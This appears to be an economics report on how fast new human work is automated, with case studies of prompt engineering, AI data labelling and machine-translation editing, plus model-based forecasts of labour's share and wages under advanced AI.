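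The number of new technologies in their data did change over time. It was steady at 25 to 30 a year before 1970, rose to a peak near 250 in the late 1980s and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. Growth in patenting probably inflates the rise, since a phrase reaches 100 patents more easily when inventors file more. But the same rise and fall appears with a threshold of 1,000 patents. The fall may be partly artificial, because the patent data end in 2016 and a technology that started slowly around 2005 had little time to reach the threshold.

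### Faster automation or slower creation

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures, the yearly balance between tasks gained and tasks lost worsened by 0.34 percentage points after 1987. Faster displacement accounts for 0.22 of that, about two-thirds, and weaker reinstatement for the rest. Their method can misclassify slower task creation as faster automation, and the reverse, so the true split could be quite different.

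Only faster automation would have shortened the lag by now, because creating new work more slowly does not change the age of the tasks that machines are already automating.

The patent evidence supports faster automation, because job losses from automating inventions grew after 1980, and slower creation of new work, because augmenting inventions yielded fewer new titles. Direct counts of new work differ. Using title counts, Esposito and Zhang estimate that 26.7% of American labour in 1950 was in titles added during the 1940s, or 2.7% a year, against 0.55% a year for 2000–2018. These counts are weak evidence that the creation of new work has collapsed, because the matched answers gave only 4.9% for the 1940s.

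Reinstatement was weaker after 1987, even though several times more new technologies appeared each year in the 1980s and 1990s than before 1970, so a shortage of inventions doesn't seem to be the cause. Either each technology created less work for people, or much of the work had not arrived yet. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because if jobs connected with a technology keep growing for 35 years, those connected with the many technologies of the late 1980s would peak only in the early 2020s, after Acemoglu and Restrepo's data end.

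Demand also affects how much new work appears. Autor and colleagues found that competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it affected, even after controlling for changes in employment and augmenting patents. Population changes that raised demand for an occupation had the opposite effect. Trade may therefore explain some of the slowdown in new work since the 1980s, in which case part of the fall in labour's share would be unrelated to how quickly machines take over tasks.

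The mix of new work has also changed. Job titles linked to technology made up 46% of employment in new work in 1950 and 33% in 2011–2023. If the other kinds of new work take longer to automate, the lag for new work could be growing even while machines take over older clerical and production work faster. Nobody has tested this, and it is only a plausible guess that a drama therapist's tasks are harder to automate than a database administrator's.

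A better test would separately count the tasks each occupation gained and lost. The Labor Department's catalogues of 1939 and 1977 and today's O\*NET all describe what workers do, so researchers could list the tasks that disappeared between editions and check which of them machines had taken over. This would give an upper limit on the lag for tasks that were new in 1977 and gone by 2020. Comparing these with tasks already in the 1939 edition would show whether the newer ones disappeared sooner.

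## Has the lag shrunk for work created since 2022?

If machines now take over new work sooner than they used to, the change should appear early in the work that AI itself created. That work is recent, consists mostly of text, and is closely tied to the technology that could automate it. Three useful test cases are writing instructions for language models, labelling and rating data to train them, and correcting machine translation. Only writing instructions has faded as a job title, mostly because people in other jobs took it on. Labelling has grown, although machines now do many of its simpler tasks. Correcting machine translation has existed for about sixty years.

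### Prompt engineering

A prompt engineer writes and tests instructions that get a language model to do a task well. People were already experimenting with prompts for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Algorithm Whisperers* describes bloggers who used analogies to get the model to invent fantasy worlds, and reports that more than 700 people were selling prompts on the marketplace PromptBase. Almost no job advertisements used the title before late 2022. In early 2023, Anthropic advertised an opening at up to $335,000 a year (Stetskov 2026, *Nobody Remembers the Last Future*).

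The best-known evidence that prompt engineering peaked comes from searches on the job site Indeed. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, the job accounted for 2 of every million American searches there in January 2023, 144 in April 2023, and 20 to 30 later. But searches measure job seekers' interest, and employers may never have offered many of these jobs.

Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, collected 20,662 LinkedIn advertisements on 7 April 2025, covering 60 countries and five data and AI jobs. Only 72 were for prompt engineers. They argue that demand was probably near its peak then, because AI agents that write their own prompts had not yet spread, but a single day's data can't confirm that. Januschewsky (2026), in *Ist Prompt Engineering tot?*, found estimates of 30%, 40% and 79% for the later fall in advertisements, but all came from blogs whose methods outsiders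 could not check. Programmez!'s *Prompt Engineer fait de la résistance* (2026) reports that the title still appeared in a French recruiter's survey of AI jobs in August 2026.

Machines did take over part of the work. In a test that Januschewsky describes, two researchers at VMware tried 60 variants of a prompt on each of three language models, using school mathematics problems. When they had the model improve its own prompt, the result almost always beat the best prompt found by hand, and took hours instead of days. IEEE Spectrum reported this in March 2024. The technical lag for tuning a prompt was therefore at most about four years from GPT-3, or a year and a half from the first job advertisements.

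Better models also made some of the work unnecessary without automating it. In another test that Januschewsky recounts, a strict template of rules raised GPT-4o's score on 100 mathematics problems from 93% to 97%. GPT-5 scored 94% on 1,317 problems both with the same template and with no added instructions.

The rest of the work moved into other jobs. In Fore (2025), *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, Indeed economist Allison Shrivastava says that prompting is a useful skill but "not an entire title". TechSpot reports that employers have made it part of jobs such as machine learning engineer. Vu and Oppenlaender's count would miss some of this work because it excludes "AI engineer", a title that overlaps with prompt engineering.

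In this report, the lag for prompt writing ends when machines write half of the prompts used in paid work, and nobody has counted how many they write. Dating the work by its job title instead might give a lag of two or three years. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in June 2026 that he no longer prompts it himself and writes loops that prompt it, but many office workers still type their own prompts.

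### Labelling and rating data

When this work began depends on how one describes it. People have earned small sums sorting pictures and text online since at least 2005, when Amazon opened its Mechanical Turk marketplace. Ranking a chatbot's answers is newer. By 2022, OpenAI was using about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The third version is newer still. A feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), explains how it arose. Chatbots trained on people's ratings got good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model learn by trial and error. To train models in a similar way on financial analysis or advertising copy, AI companies began paying professionals to write ideal answers and detailed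 criteria for judging other answers.

Language models soon learned to sort text, the oldest of these tasks. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that early comparisons after ChatGPT's release often found models more effective than individual crowd workers, and that models increasingly do the simpler labelling that once needed crowds. If sorting text began as paid online work in 2005 and models could do it by about 2023, its technical lag was about 18 years.

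Specialist labelling took longer to automate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested models on five datasets from three specialist fields and found that they still performed worse than human experts. By September 2026, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* had models revise a codebook, the written rules for classifying material, with a small amount of expert help. The revised codebook outperformed one that experts had developed by hand. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how fast models improved, but people's part of the work seems to be narrowing to the hard cases.

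Layoffs do not necessarily show that work has been automated. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 generalist "AI tutors", about a third of a team of 1,500 (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*). It also promised to increase its specialists tenfold (Entrepreneur, *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, 2025). In June 2026 it paused hiring of specialists (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot*, 2026), though its team still included hundreds of experts a week later. xAI may have found that models could do the generalists' work, or it may have wanted different data or lower costs.

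Training-data projects also end for reasons other than automation. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, abruptly closed a project for Meta that had employed 5,000 labellers at its peak, then offered them work on another. The 凤凰网 feature follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and took a Mercor job writing criteria. That project paused after two days and never resumed, and she moved to rating chatbot conversations.

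Total spending was still rising. Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in mid-2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), up from an earlier figure of $2 million in Moneywise. At that rate the company spends about $1.5 billion a year, which would cover some 21,000 jobs at average American pay. The daily total averages about $133 per contractor, so most of them probably work part-time. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes these workers as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, new graduates and employees with a second income. No study seems to have followed the generalists whom xAI dismissed.

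The labelling business resembles the model of Farboodi and colleagues, in which people keep a task until their work has left enough data for a machine to learn it, except that in labelling the data are the product. Each kind of labelling might therefore last only a few years, while the occupation keeps growing as long as AI companies keep finding things that their models do badly.

### Correcting machine translation

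People were correcting machine translations decades before 2022. An American committee reviewing machine translation considered the cost of correcting its output in 1966, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for this work in 2017. Better programs have probably moved many translators from translating to correcting since 2022.

Nobody can date the peak of work correcting machine translations, because translation companies seldom publish how much of their work passes through an editor, and American occupational statistics group people who correct machine output with people who translate from scratch. Programs have automated some of the correcting by estimating the quality of each translated sentence and letting the best through without an editor. Free translation services also produce vast amounts of text that nobody corrects, but that shouldn't count as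 automation, because nobody would have paid to have most of it corrected.

Suppose, as an invented example, that machines passed the halfway mark for paid work in 2022. The lag would be 56 years counting from the 1966 review, but only five counting from the standard. Counting from the standard would make the oldest of the three kinds of work look almost as short-lived as prompt engineering.

| Work | First paid | Peak demand | What machines took over | What happened to the people or the remaining work |
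|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | Between 2020 and 2022 | Job searches April 2023; employers' demand probably 2023–2025 | Tuning a prompt, by March 2024 | Became part of other jobs |
| Labelling and rating | 2005 for online sorting; by 2022 for rating chatbots | No peak yet in spending on experts | Much simple sorting, from about 2023 | Moved towards expert criteria and hard cases |
| Correcting machine translation | By 1966 | Unknown | Sentences that a program judges good enough | Stayed with translators, in unknown amounts |

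### What employers pay for new skills

Job titles are a poor record of recent new work. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, says AI created 13 job categories there that did not exist two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (2026). The advertising group WPP, by contrast, replaced 55,000 job titles, about one for every two employees, with 600 types of role covering 85% of its staff, as Grainger (2026) reports in *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles*. Those titles could have disappeared without any tasks being automated.

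Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, look at skills instead. They count a skill as new if fewer than 1% of the American job advertisements that listed it between 2010 and 2024 appeared in the first two years of that period. By this rule, "ChatGPT" and "TikTok" are new skills but "Microsoft Office" is not. The rule identifies 2,046 new skills, and by 2024 about one in ten advertisements listed at least one of them.

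The researchers then compared pay in 53 million job advertisements from 2020 to 2024, matching them by occupation, industry, county and year. Advertisements that listed a new skill offered 4.4% more pay, or 2.3% more under the strictest comparison. Skills in building AI tools came with about 9% more pay, and skills in using them about 4%. A new job title came with no extra pay unless the advertisement also listed a new skill.

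That result seems to conflict with Autor and colleagues' finding that workers in titles added since 2000 earn about 4.7% more than comparable workers. Both can be true because Koll and colleagues hold skills constant when they measure what a title is worth. If a new title pays more because of the skills involved, their measure attributes the extra pay to those skills, not to the title.

The gap between 9% and 4% fits what happened to prompt engineering, since far more people can learn to use a chatbot than to build one. The estimate pools five years, so it doesn't show whether the premium for using AI is already fading. As with job titles, a decline in the premium wouldn't prove that the work had been automated.

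Richardson and Wang (2026), in *Unbundling jobs*, try to put a price on individual tasks. Their project is a collaboration between the payroll company ADP and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Economists have long estimated how much each feature of a product adds to its price, and ADP Research (2026) proposed doing the same for the tasks in a job. Richardson and Wang linked job advertisements to the pay of about 7,000 workers in selected IT jobs at more than 600 employers from 2019 to 2025. They estimated how much each of 25 tasks raised or lowered pay, controlling for age, gender, year and employer.

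Five tasks were worth less in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022:

- diagnosing problems with systems or equipment;
- developing models of systems, processes or products;
- documenting technical designs and procedures;
- setting up computer systems and networks;
- explaining the technical details of products.

Language models write documentation and explanations well, so AI is a plausible cause. But the comparison includes no workers outside IT, and payroll in computer services peaked in late 2022 and then fell, which could have lowered pay for these tasks even without AI. The tasks also come from job ads, which may not match the work people did. Richardson and Wang call the results an early proof of concept. All five tasks are much older than ChatGPT. If AI did lower their value, the lag may be getting shorter for old work, but that wouldn't show that new work is being automated sooner.

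### What payrolls show

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to study AI and employment more broadly. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Relative to the less exposed occupations, that is a shortfall of about 19%, up from 15% in the data to July 2025. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. The paper finds no such gap among experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

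Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about the cause of the gap, which shrinks when they account for education, partly predates the wide use of generative AI, and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also find that young workers lost ground in work that relies on written knowledge, while experienced workers gained in work that relies on practice. If that pattern is real, new work might be hard for AI to automate at first, because nobody has written down how to do it. Prompt engineering techniques, however, were widely available online within months.

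Esposito and Zhang studied official records of jobs gained and lost at American workplaces, covering 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries more exposed to language models did not create more jobs at new workplaces than similar industries. At continuing workplaces, an industry one standard deviation more exposed lost an extra 1.1% of its 2019 employment, but the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be zero.

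Esposito and Zhang expected to see little effect, because the 0.23% dip in paid hours they simulate for gradual AI improvement is too small to detect in the data. A sudden improvement of the same size would have cut hours by 4.6% at once, and no such drop occurred. They acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

They argue, using evidence from the computing era, that the statistics record losses promptly and new work late. Where exposure to automating patents was one standard deviation higher, firms that existed before 1977 had lost about 5 points more employment by 1982, relative to their industry's 1978 level. Newer firms had made up less than one point of that loss. By 1998 they had made up about 6 of 9 points, though the 1998 figures are too uncertain to rely on.

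One study finds that new business formation rose by more than 10% after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help with founding a firm, and another finds a rise of about 20% in the more exposed industries. These studies count applications, registrations and start-ups, many of them with few or no employees, so a founder who uses AI to avoid hiring anyone counts as a new firm.

Both researchers work at micro1, an AI-training company, so they have a stake in the idea that AI creates work. They openly state the weakness of their result, but an undetectable effect may not be the early stage of a recovery. Their stronger point is that AI-training work is almost entirely contract work, which does not appear on payrolls. The largest clear case of new work since 2022 is therefore nearly absent from the records that economists would use to date it.

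Esposito and Zhang also collect evidence from job advertisements, which suggests a shift in hiring. A study of nearly all American advertisements up to March 2025 found that those for routine work fell by 13% after ChatGPT's release, while those for analytical, technical and creative work rose by 20%. According to the data company Revelio Labs, employment in AI-related roles had grown by 19% since November 2022, compared with 3% in other roles. None of these figures separates tasks that emerged after 2022 from older ones.

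### From a few short-lived titles to a trend

People cite prompt engineering because it faded fast. Examples chosen for that reason would turn up even if the lag had not changed. Suppose that people began 1,000 new tasks at the end of 2022 and that the hazard of automation is still 2% a year, which gives an average lag of 50 years. By the end of 2026, machines would have taken over about 77 of the tasks, after two years on average. Someone looking for work that AI created and then destroyed would therefore find dozens of real examples. If the hazard had doubled to 4%, there would be about 148 examples, but their average lag would still be about two years.

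Earlier periods had short-lived work too. In the late 1990s, firms hired programmers to fix software that couldn't handle the year 2000, and most of that work ended soon afterwards because the problem had passed.

Rawat's study of job advertisements uses a fairer sample, because he identified his groups of unusual advertisements before knowing what became of them. About four-fifths of them never grew into an established occupation during the two years he covered, though prompt engineer did better than most. Most new kinds of job advertisement evidently disappear, sometimes because a brief surge in gig work has passed. Without a similar count for the 1990s or 2000s, nobody can say whether new titles now disappear more often.

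A test of the trend would start from a list fixed by a rule, such as Koll and colleagues' list of new skills, which includes a skill that employers wanted only briefly in 2014 if it appeared in at least 100 advertisements. Researchers could take the skills that emerged in the early 2010s and those that emerged in 2021 and 2022, break each into tasks, and check which tasks people still do four years after the skill emerged. With 300 tasks in each group, a hazard of 2% a year would mean about 23 automated tasks, and a hazard of 4% about 44, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers would have to record separately the tasks that moved into other jobs or stopped being needed, or they would wrongly count much of prompt engineering as automated.

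## Forecasting labour's share and the need for human work

To forecast labour's task share, n, an analyst needs its starting value and the two rates that change it. Job-title counts and the fall in labour's share of income since the early 2000s gave n = 0.60, a creation rate of 0.0033 a year and an automation rate of 0.0063. If both rates stay where they are,

n after 20 years = 0.60 + 20 × (0.0033 − 0.0063) = 0.54.

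The table repeats the same calculation for other rates, as an illustration. The last column differs only in assuming that every human task has the same yearly chance of passing to machines, rather than that the same number of tasks pass each year.

| Scenario | Creation rate | Automation rate | n after 20 years | n after 20 years, constant chance per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates stay the same | 0.0033 | 0.0063 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
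| Automation doubles | 0.0033 | 0.0126 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Creation and automation both double | 0.0066 | 0.0126 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Automation quadruples | 0.0033 | 0.0252 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Machines do every new task from the start | 0 | 0.0063 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The last two columns start from the same pace, since 0.0063 is about 1% of 0.60. They diverge as the number of human tasks falls, because a constant chance applied to fewer tasks gives fewer automations. At today's rates the two columns barely differ, but if the automation rate quadruples, people keep 30% of tasks under a constant chance, compared with 16% under the other assumption. Labour's share has already fallen from 0.60 to about 0.54, and starting there lowers every figure in the fourth column by 0.06.

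In the bottom row, the lag for new work is zero. People still do 47% of tasks after 20 years, which is more than if automation doubles. Compared with the top row, they have lost only the new tasks they would otherwise have gained, which come to 20 × 0.0033 = 0.066. Machines take over people's existing tasks at the old pace and no new human tasks replace them, so the last would be automated after 95 years.

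Old tasks might be automated faster, though, because a machine that can learn any new task immediately could probably learn most old ones too. If new work is automated immediately and old work is automated four times as fast as before, n falls to about 0.10 in 20 years.

The bottom row also depends on how much new work the job-title counts miss. Many pairs of rates fit the same fall in labour's share, and the next table compares three of them.

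| True creation rate | True automation rate | n after 20 years, rates unchanged | n after 20 years, machines do all new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0033 | 0.0063 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Anyone who only extrapolates can ignore the missing turnover. It becomes decisive for the question of what happens when new work stops going to people. In the last row, people hold their position by moving quickly into new tasks, so they lose it quickly when the new tasks stop. (With a constant chance per task, the 0.14 becomes 0.28.)

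### When n is a poor guide to labour's share

So far the forecast treats n as labour's share of income, which is right only if firms spend the same amount on every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how far n and labour's share have diverged in American private business. They had ChatGPT list tasks that have been essential for decades and judge how automated each one was at various dates. The fraction of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%.

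On these figures, n fell from 0.67 to 0.19 while labour's share fell from 65% to 58%. In 1950 firms spent about the same on a human task as on a machine task, but by 2023 they spent nearly six times as much on a human task as on a machine task.

Jones and Tonetti's explanation is that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3, so when machines make a task cheaper, firms buy only a little more of it and their spending on it falls. Spending shifts to the tasks that are still expensive, which are mostly done by people. They estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating more tasks raises capital's share, while improving the machines lowers it, and these effects have nearly cancelled out for seventy years.

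They call the measurement of automation "heroic", and their results depend on it. If machines took over tasks at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap in productivity growth for private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their task list also leaves out anything people began doing after 1950, so their n can only fall. Their 0.19 therefore isn't comparable with the 0.60 used above.

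Their series helps to choose between the last two columns of the first table. The share of remaining human tasks that passed to machines each year works out at about 1.6% for 1950–1975, 1.9% for 1975–2000 and 1.7% for 2000–2023, while the number of tasks lost per year fell by more than half over the same period. A constant chance of automation per task therefore fits better than a constant number of tasks automated each year, which makes the gentler forecasts more plausible if the future resembles the past.

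Workers' share of income can also fall without any task being automated. If a few firms own the best AI systems and charge well above cost, they collect a rent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) holds this rent at about an eighth of output in most runs, but it reaches about a quarter when it rises with automation. The paper also cites Matthew Rognlie's 2015 finding that housing and price mark-ups explain much of the measured rise in capital's share. If housing and mark-ups caused a third of the recent fall in labour's share, the automation rate would be 0.0053 instead of 0.0063, and n after 20 years would be 0.56.

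### Share of income, wages and need

People who ask whether human work will stay relevant may be asking whether workers will get a large share of income, whether wages will buy a good living, or whether output would drop badly if people stopped working. These questions need separate forecasts.

Wages and labour's share have often moved in opposite directions. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy there is a labour share at which wages are highest, and that this share depends only on capital per worker. When labour's share is higher than this, further automation raises wages while lowering labour's share. Autor and Kausik estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all above that level, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

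Workers could therefore be better paid even if n falls to 0.41 as forecast. The same theorem implies that once n is below the wage-maximising share, more automation makes workers poorer.

Neither labour's share of income nor the wage measures whether output needs people. Software adds little to national income, but many firms could not operate for a day without it. Labour could likewise earn a small share and still be indispensable, or earn a tolerable wage doing work that nobody strictly needs.

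### Machines that learn new work as fast as people

In *Will we ever run out of new jobs?*, Kohler argues that the lag between the emergence of new work and its automation will eventually fall to zero. Kohler acknowledges that most people once farmed, and that their descendants found other jobs after machines took over nearly all of that work. Coal mining likewise largely ended the trade of charcoal burning.

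The argument goes that people could change work each time because they learned the new tasks before machines could. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the use of accumulated knowledge, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Machines with only crystallised intelligence must wait for data on a new task. If a machine matches people in fluid intelligence and costs no more to employ, it can learn a new task as soon as somebody wants it done.

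Kohler also argues against expecting people to keep moving into harder work. Some problems, such as predicting a financial crisis, may be unlimited in complexity, but the human brain can handle only so much. Machines can take over this work without solving such problems perfectly, as long as they do better than people for the same money, and few economists predicted the 2008 crisis.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about the premises. Language models were weak at unfamiliar problems when Kohler wrote, in the era of GPT-4, and they have improved a great deal since. The premise about cost is more doubtful. Employers compare the price of a machine with the wage, and people who have lost their old tasks may accept a lower wage for new ones, which could make them cheaper than the machine. In that case people would still be employed in some new work, but at low pay.

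The argument also concerns only the inflow of new tasks. As the scenarios show, people could still be doing nearly half of all tasks two decades after an economy reached Kohler's zero lag.

### Whether human tasks run out

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, go further and argue that new work consists of things people could already do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task a person can.) They break work into "atomistic" tasks, far smaller than the entries in O\*NET. Prompt engineering was a new job, but it consists of deciding what output one wants, typing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things before language models. On this view, a new job is automated at once if machines can already do its parts.

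Korinek and Suh rank these small tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computing power grows, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. Because the brain has finite computing capacity, there may be a hardest human task, which machines will eventually be able to do. The ranking may also have no end, in which case some tasks will always remain for people.

Wages in the model rise with automation while the gain from cheaper production outweighs the loss from crowding, then fall as people crowd into fewer tasks. At some point so few human-only tasks are left that people also have to do tasks machines can do, and then a person earns only what a unit of capital earns. In one example, there is ten times as much capital as labour and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%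 as machines' share of tasks goes from 83% to 91%, so extrapolating from the first 80% would give a badly wrong forecast.

They then simulate four paths. All begin with machines doing 61% of tasks and labour earning 66% of income, so n and labour's share again differ widely.

| Path | How human tasks run out | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of those remaining each year, without end | Rise about as fast as output, which grows 2% a year |
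| Baseline AGI | None left after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None left after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many within a few years, then a slow tail | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

When the ranking has no end, the result depends on whether capital accumulates faster than human tasks disappear. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow at 18% a year in the long run. If remaining human tasks shrink by more than 18% a year, wages collapse. If they shrink by less than 9%, wages rise indefinitely and labour's share settles above zero, even though n goes to zero. Between 9% and 18%, wages rise more slowly than output, so labour's share goes to zero. (Korinek and Suh's proposition puts the limit at one in this range, but their own growth rates imply zero.)

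The historical rate of 1% to 2% is far below either threshold. That is reassuring only if the ranking has no end. Past data can't show whether it ends, because wages also rise at first on the baseline AGI path.

The 18% figure also depends on the assumption that only capital and labour limit production. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce input, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years people earn no more than capital does. But if machines also speed up technical progress by automating research, wages recover from a collapse and keep growing.

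### Tasks that hold back the rest

Jones and Tonetti's model gives the main reason to expect a slow decline. The essential tasks done least productively, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit total output however productive machines become at other tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and they calculate that unlimited productivity in all the tasks software does would raise output by about 2%, or less at their preferred elasticity. Unlimited productivity in cognitive work that now earns a third of national income would raise output by only 18%.

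The second figure depends heavily on how well tasks substitute for one another. At an elasticity of 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, which supports a low value. That estimate comes from an economy where people did much of the essential work, and it may not hold once machines can do nearly all of it.

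Within a single job, the same mechanism can make the remaining work more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans, writing for EIG, discusses Dario Amodei's remark that if machines do 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents can spend the day on strategy, and better, cheaper service may attract more clients. If it doesn't, the same work needs fewer lawyers. Gans argues that an analyst needs an estimate of demand, as well as a list of automated tasks, to predict which will happen.

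Over the long run, Jones and Tonetti's forecasts for labour's share depend on the last few tasks:

- If 3% of tasks always need a person, capital's share falls to zero, workers get all the income, and growth slows to about 0.5% a year, the pace at which people themselves improve.
- If machines eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100% and growth explodes.
- If the human fraction shrinks towards zero without reaching it, capital's share stays near 37%.

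At the historical pace of automation, growth on these three paths is indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the paths separate before 2060. In both cases, labour's share is a poor guide to which path the economy is on until the paths separate. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

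These simulations contain no new tasks. Jones and Tonetti considered adding them, but where every task is essential, an extra task can reduce output. They instead treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks, so that a tractor is a new way of tilling soil. Korinek and Suh's simulations also have a fixed list of tasks. Economists do not seem to have published simulations of the same economy with and without new human tasks, so the gap between 0.54 and 0.47 in the first table is about the simplest version of that comparison. The difference could be larger in a weak-link economy, because a new essential task that only people can do would attract a lot of spending.

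### If machines can do everything essential

Restrepo assumes, by contrast, that enough computing power can do any task. He calls work a bottleneck if growth would stall without more of it, as with energy or food, and supplementary if the economy could grow without more of it, as perhaps with literature or hospitality. People can't remain the only ones doing bottleneck work, because its price would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until computing became cheaper. Supplementary work can stay with people.

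Because the cost of replacing people with computing caps their pay, Restrepo concludes that labour's share cannot exceed the fraction of all computing capacity, in brains and computers together, that is in human brains. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers in 2023. On these figures, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of the computers. The computers' capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times before the limit fell to one half. Labour's share could therefore stay high for years after AGI arrives if replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain performs, but it would fall much sooner if machines need far less.

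Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than they were before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always cut themselves off from AI and produce what they produced before, so the market must pay them at least that much. Korinek and Suh's finding that wages collapse does not contradict this, because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's pre-AGI economy has no computing, and his workers need only their own skills. Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty of capital, and if they cut themselves off, they would have to rent that capital at the price the AI economy pays for it.

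Korinek and Suh's parameters determine the size of the difference. In the table's scenario, machines suddenly become able to do every task, before anyone has built more of them, and initial output is 100.

| | At the start | Machines can do everything |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | 66 | 23 |
| Income from capital | 34 | 108 |
| Total | 100 | 131 |

Total income rises by nearly a third and wages fall by almost two-thirds. Restrepo notes that when production needs other scarce inputs, his result applies to the sum of wages and the income from those inputs. A household that owns a proportional share of the capital ends up better off, while one that lives on wages alone loses heavily.

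Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, observe that everyone has exactly one brain, whereas ownership of capital is very unequal. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is 0.75 for American wealth and 0.42 for American income before redistribution. In their framework, if AI stays a tool that needs human thought, AI's share of income shrinks towards zero and people keep everything that does not go to physical capital. If AI can do all essential tasks alone, the income goes to the owners of computers and robots.

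| Assumption | Labour's share in the long run | Wages | Does output need people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh: human tasks never run out, slow automation | Settles above zero | Rise indefinitely | Yes |
| Korinek and Suh: machines can do every task | Falls to zero | Fall to what a unit of capital earns | No |
| Jones and Tonetti: 3% of tasks always need people | Rises to 100% | Grow about 0.5% a year | Yes |
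| Restrepo: computing can do everything | Falls to zero | Capped by the cost of computing, but above those of an economy without it | No |

In Restrepo's case, people may still have jobs and decent pay. But if half of them stopped working, the economy would barely shrink, whereas today it would collapse.

### Demand for human service

Some buyers may want a person to do the work even when a machine could do it. If households always spend a fifth of their income on services they will accept only from people, labour's share can't fall much below a fifth, however small n becomes. It can fall somewhat below because some of that spending goes on premises and equipment. Korinek and Suh call work that buyers want done by people "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, if there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything.

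They doubt that the preference would last in every case. If machines became demonstrably fairer than human judges, it would be hard to justify leaving verdicts to people, and a sufficiently good robot might pass for a human priest. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. These examples are persuasive where results matter most, as in medicine, but less so for a concert or a dinner party, where buyers are partly paying for the presence of people. Neither paper measures how much people would spend on human service once they had a cheaper and better alternative.

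Governments could also restrict automation. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace of automation that would make wages grow fastest on their 20-year path to AGI. The restriction starts to limit automation in about year 14 and turns the collapse in wages into steady growth, but the economy eventually gives up nearly all the output it could have had.

### Slow adoption and the latest forecasts

Employers may also take years to use what machines can do. In one scenario, machines can do every new task from the day it appears, but people keep doing each task for 15 years while firms reorganise. With the starting rates from the first table, n after 20 years is 0.52, against 0.47 with immediate adoption and 0.54 with no change, so the delay postpones most of the loss but doesn't prevent it.

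Restrepo finds that the reason for the delay affects wages. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task only once it is profitable, workers move gradually to other work, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate a task as soon as they can, and wages in the affected work can drop suddenly.

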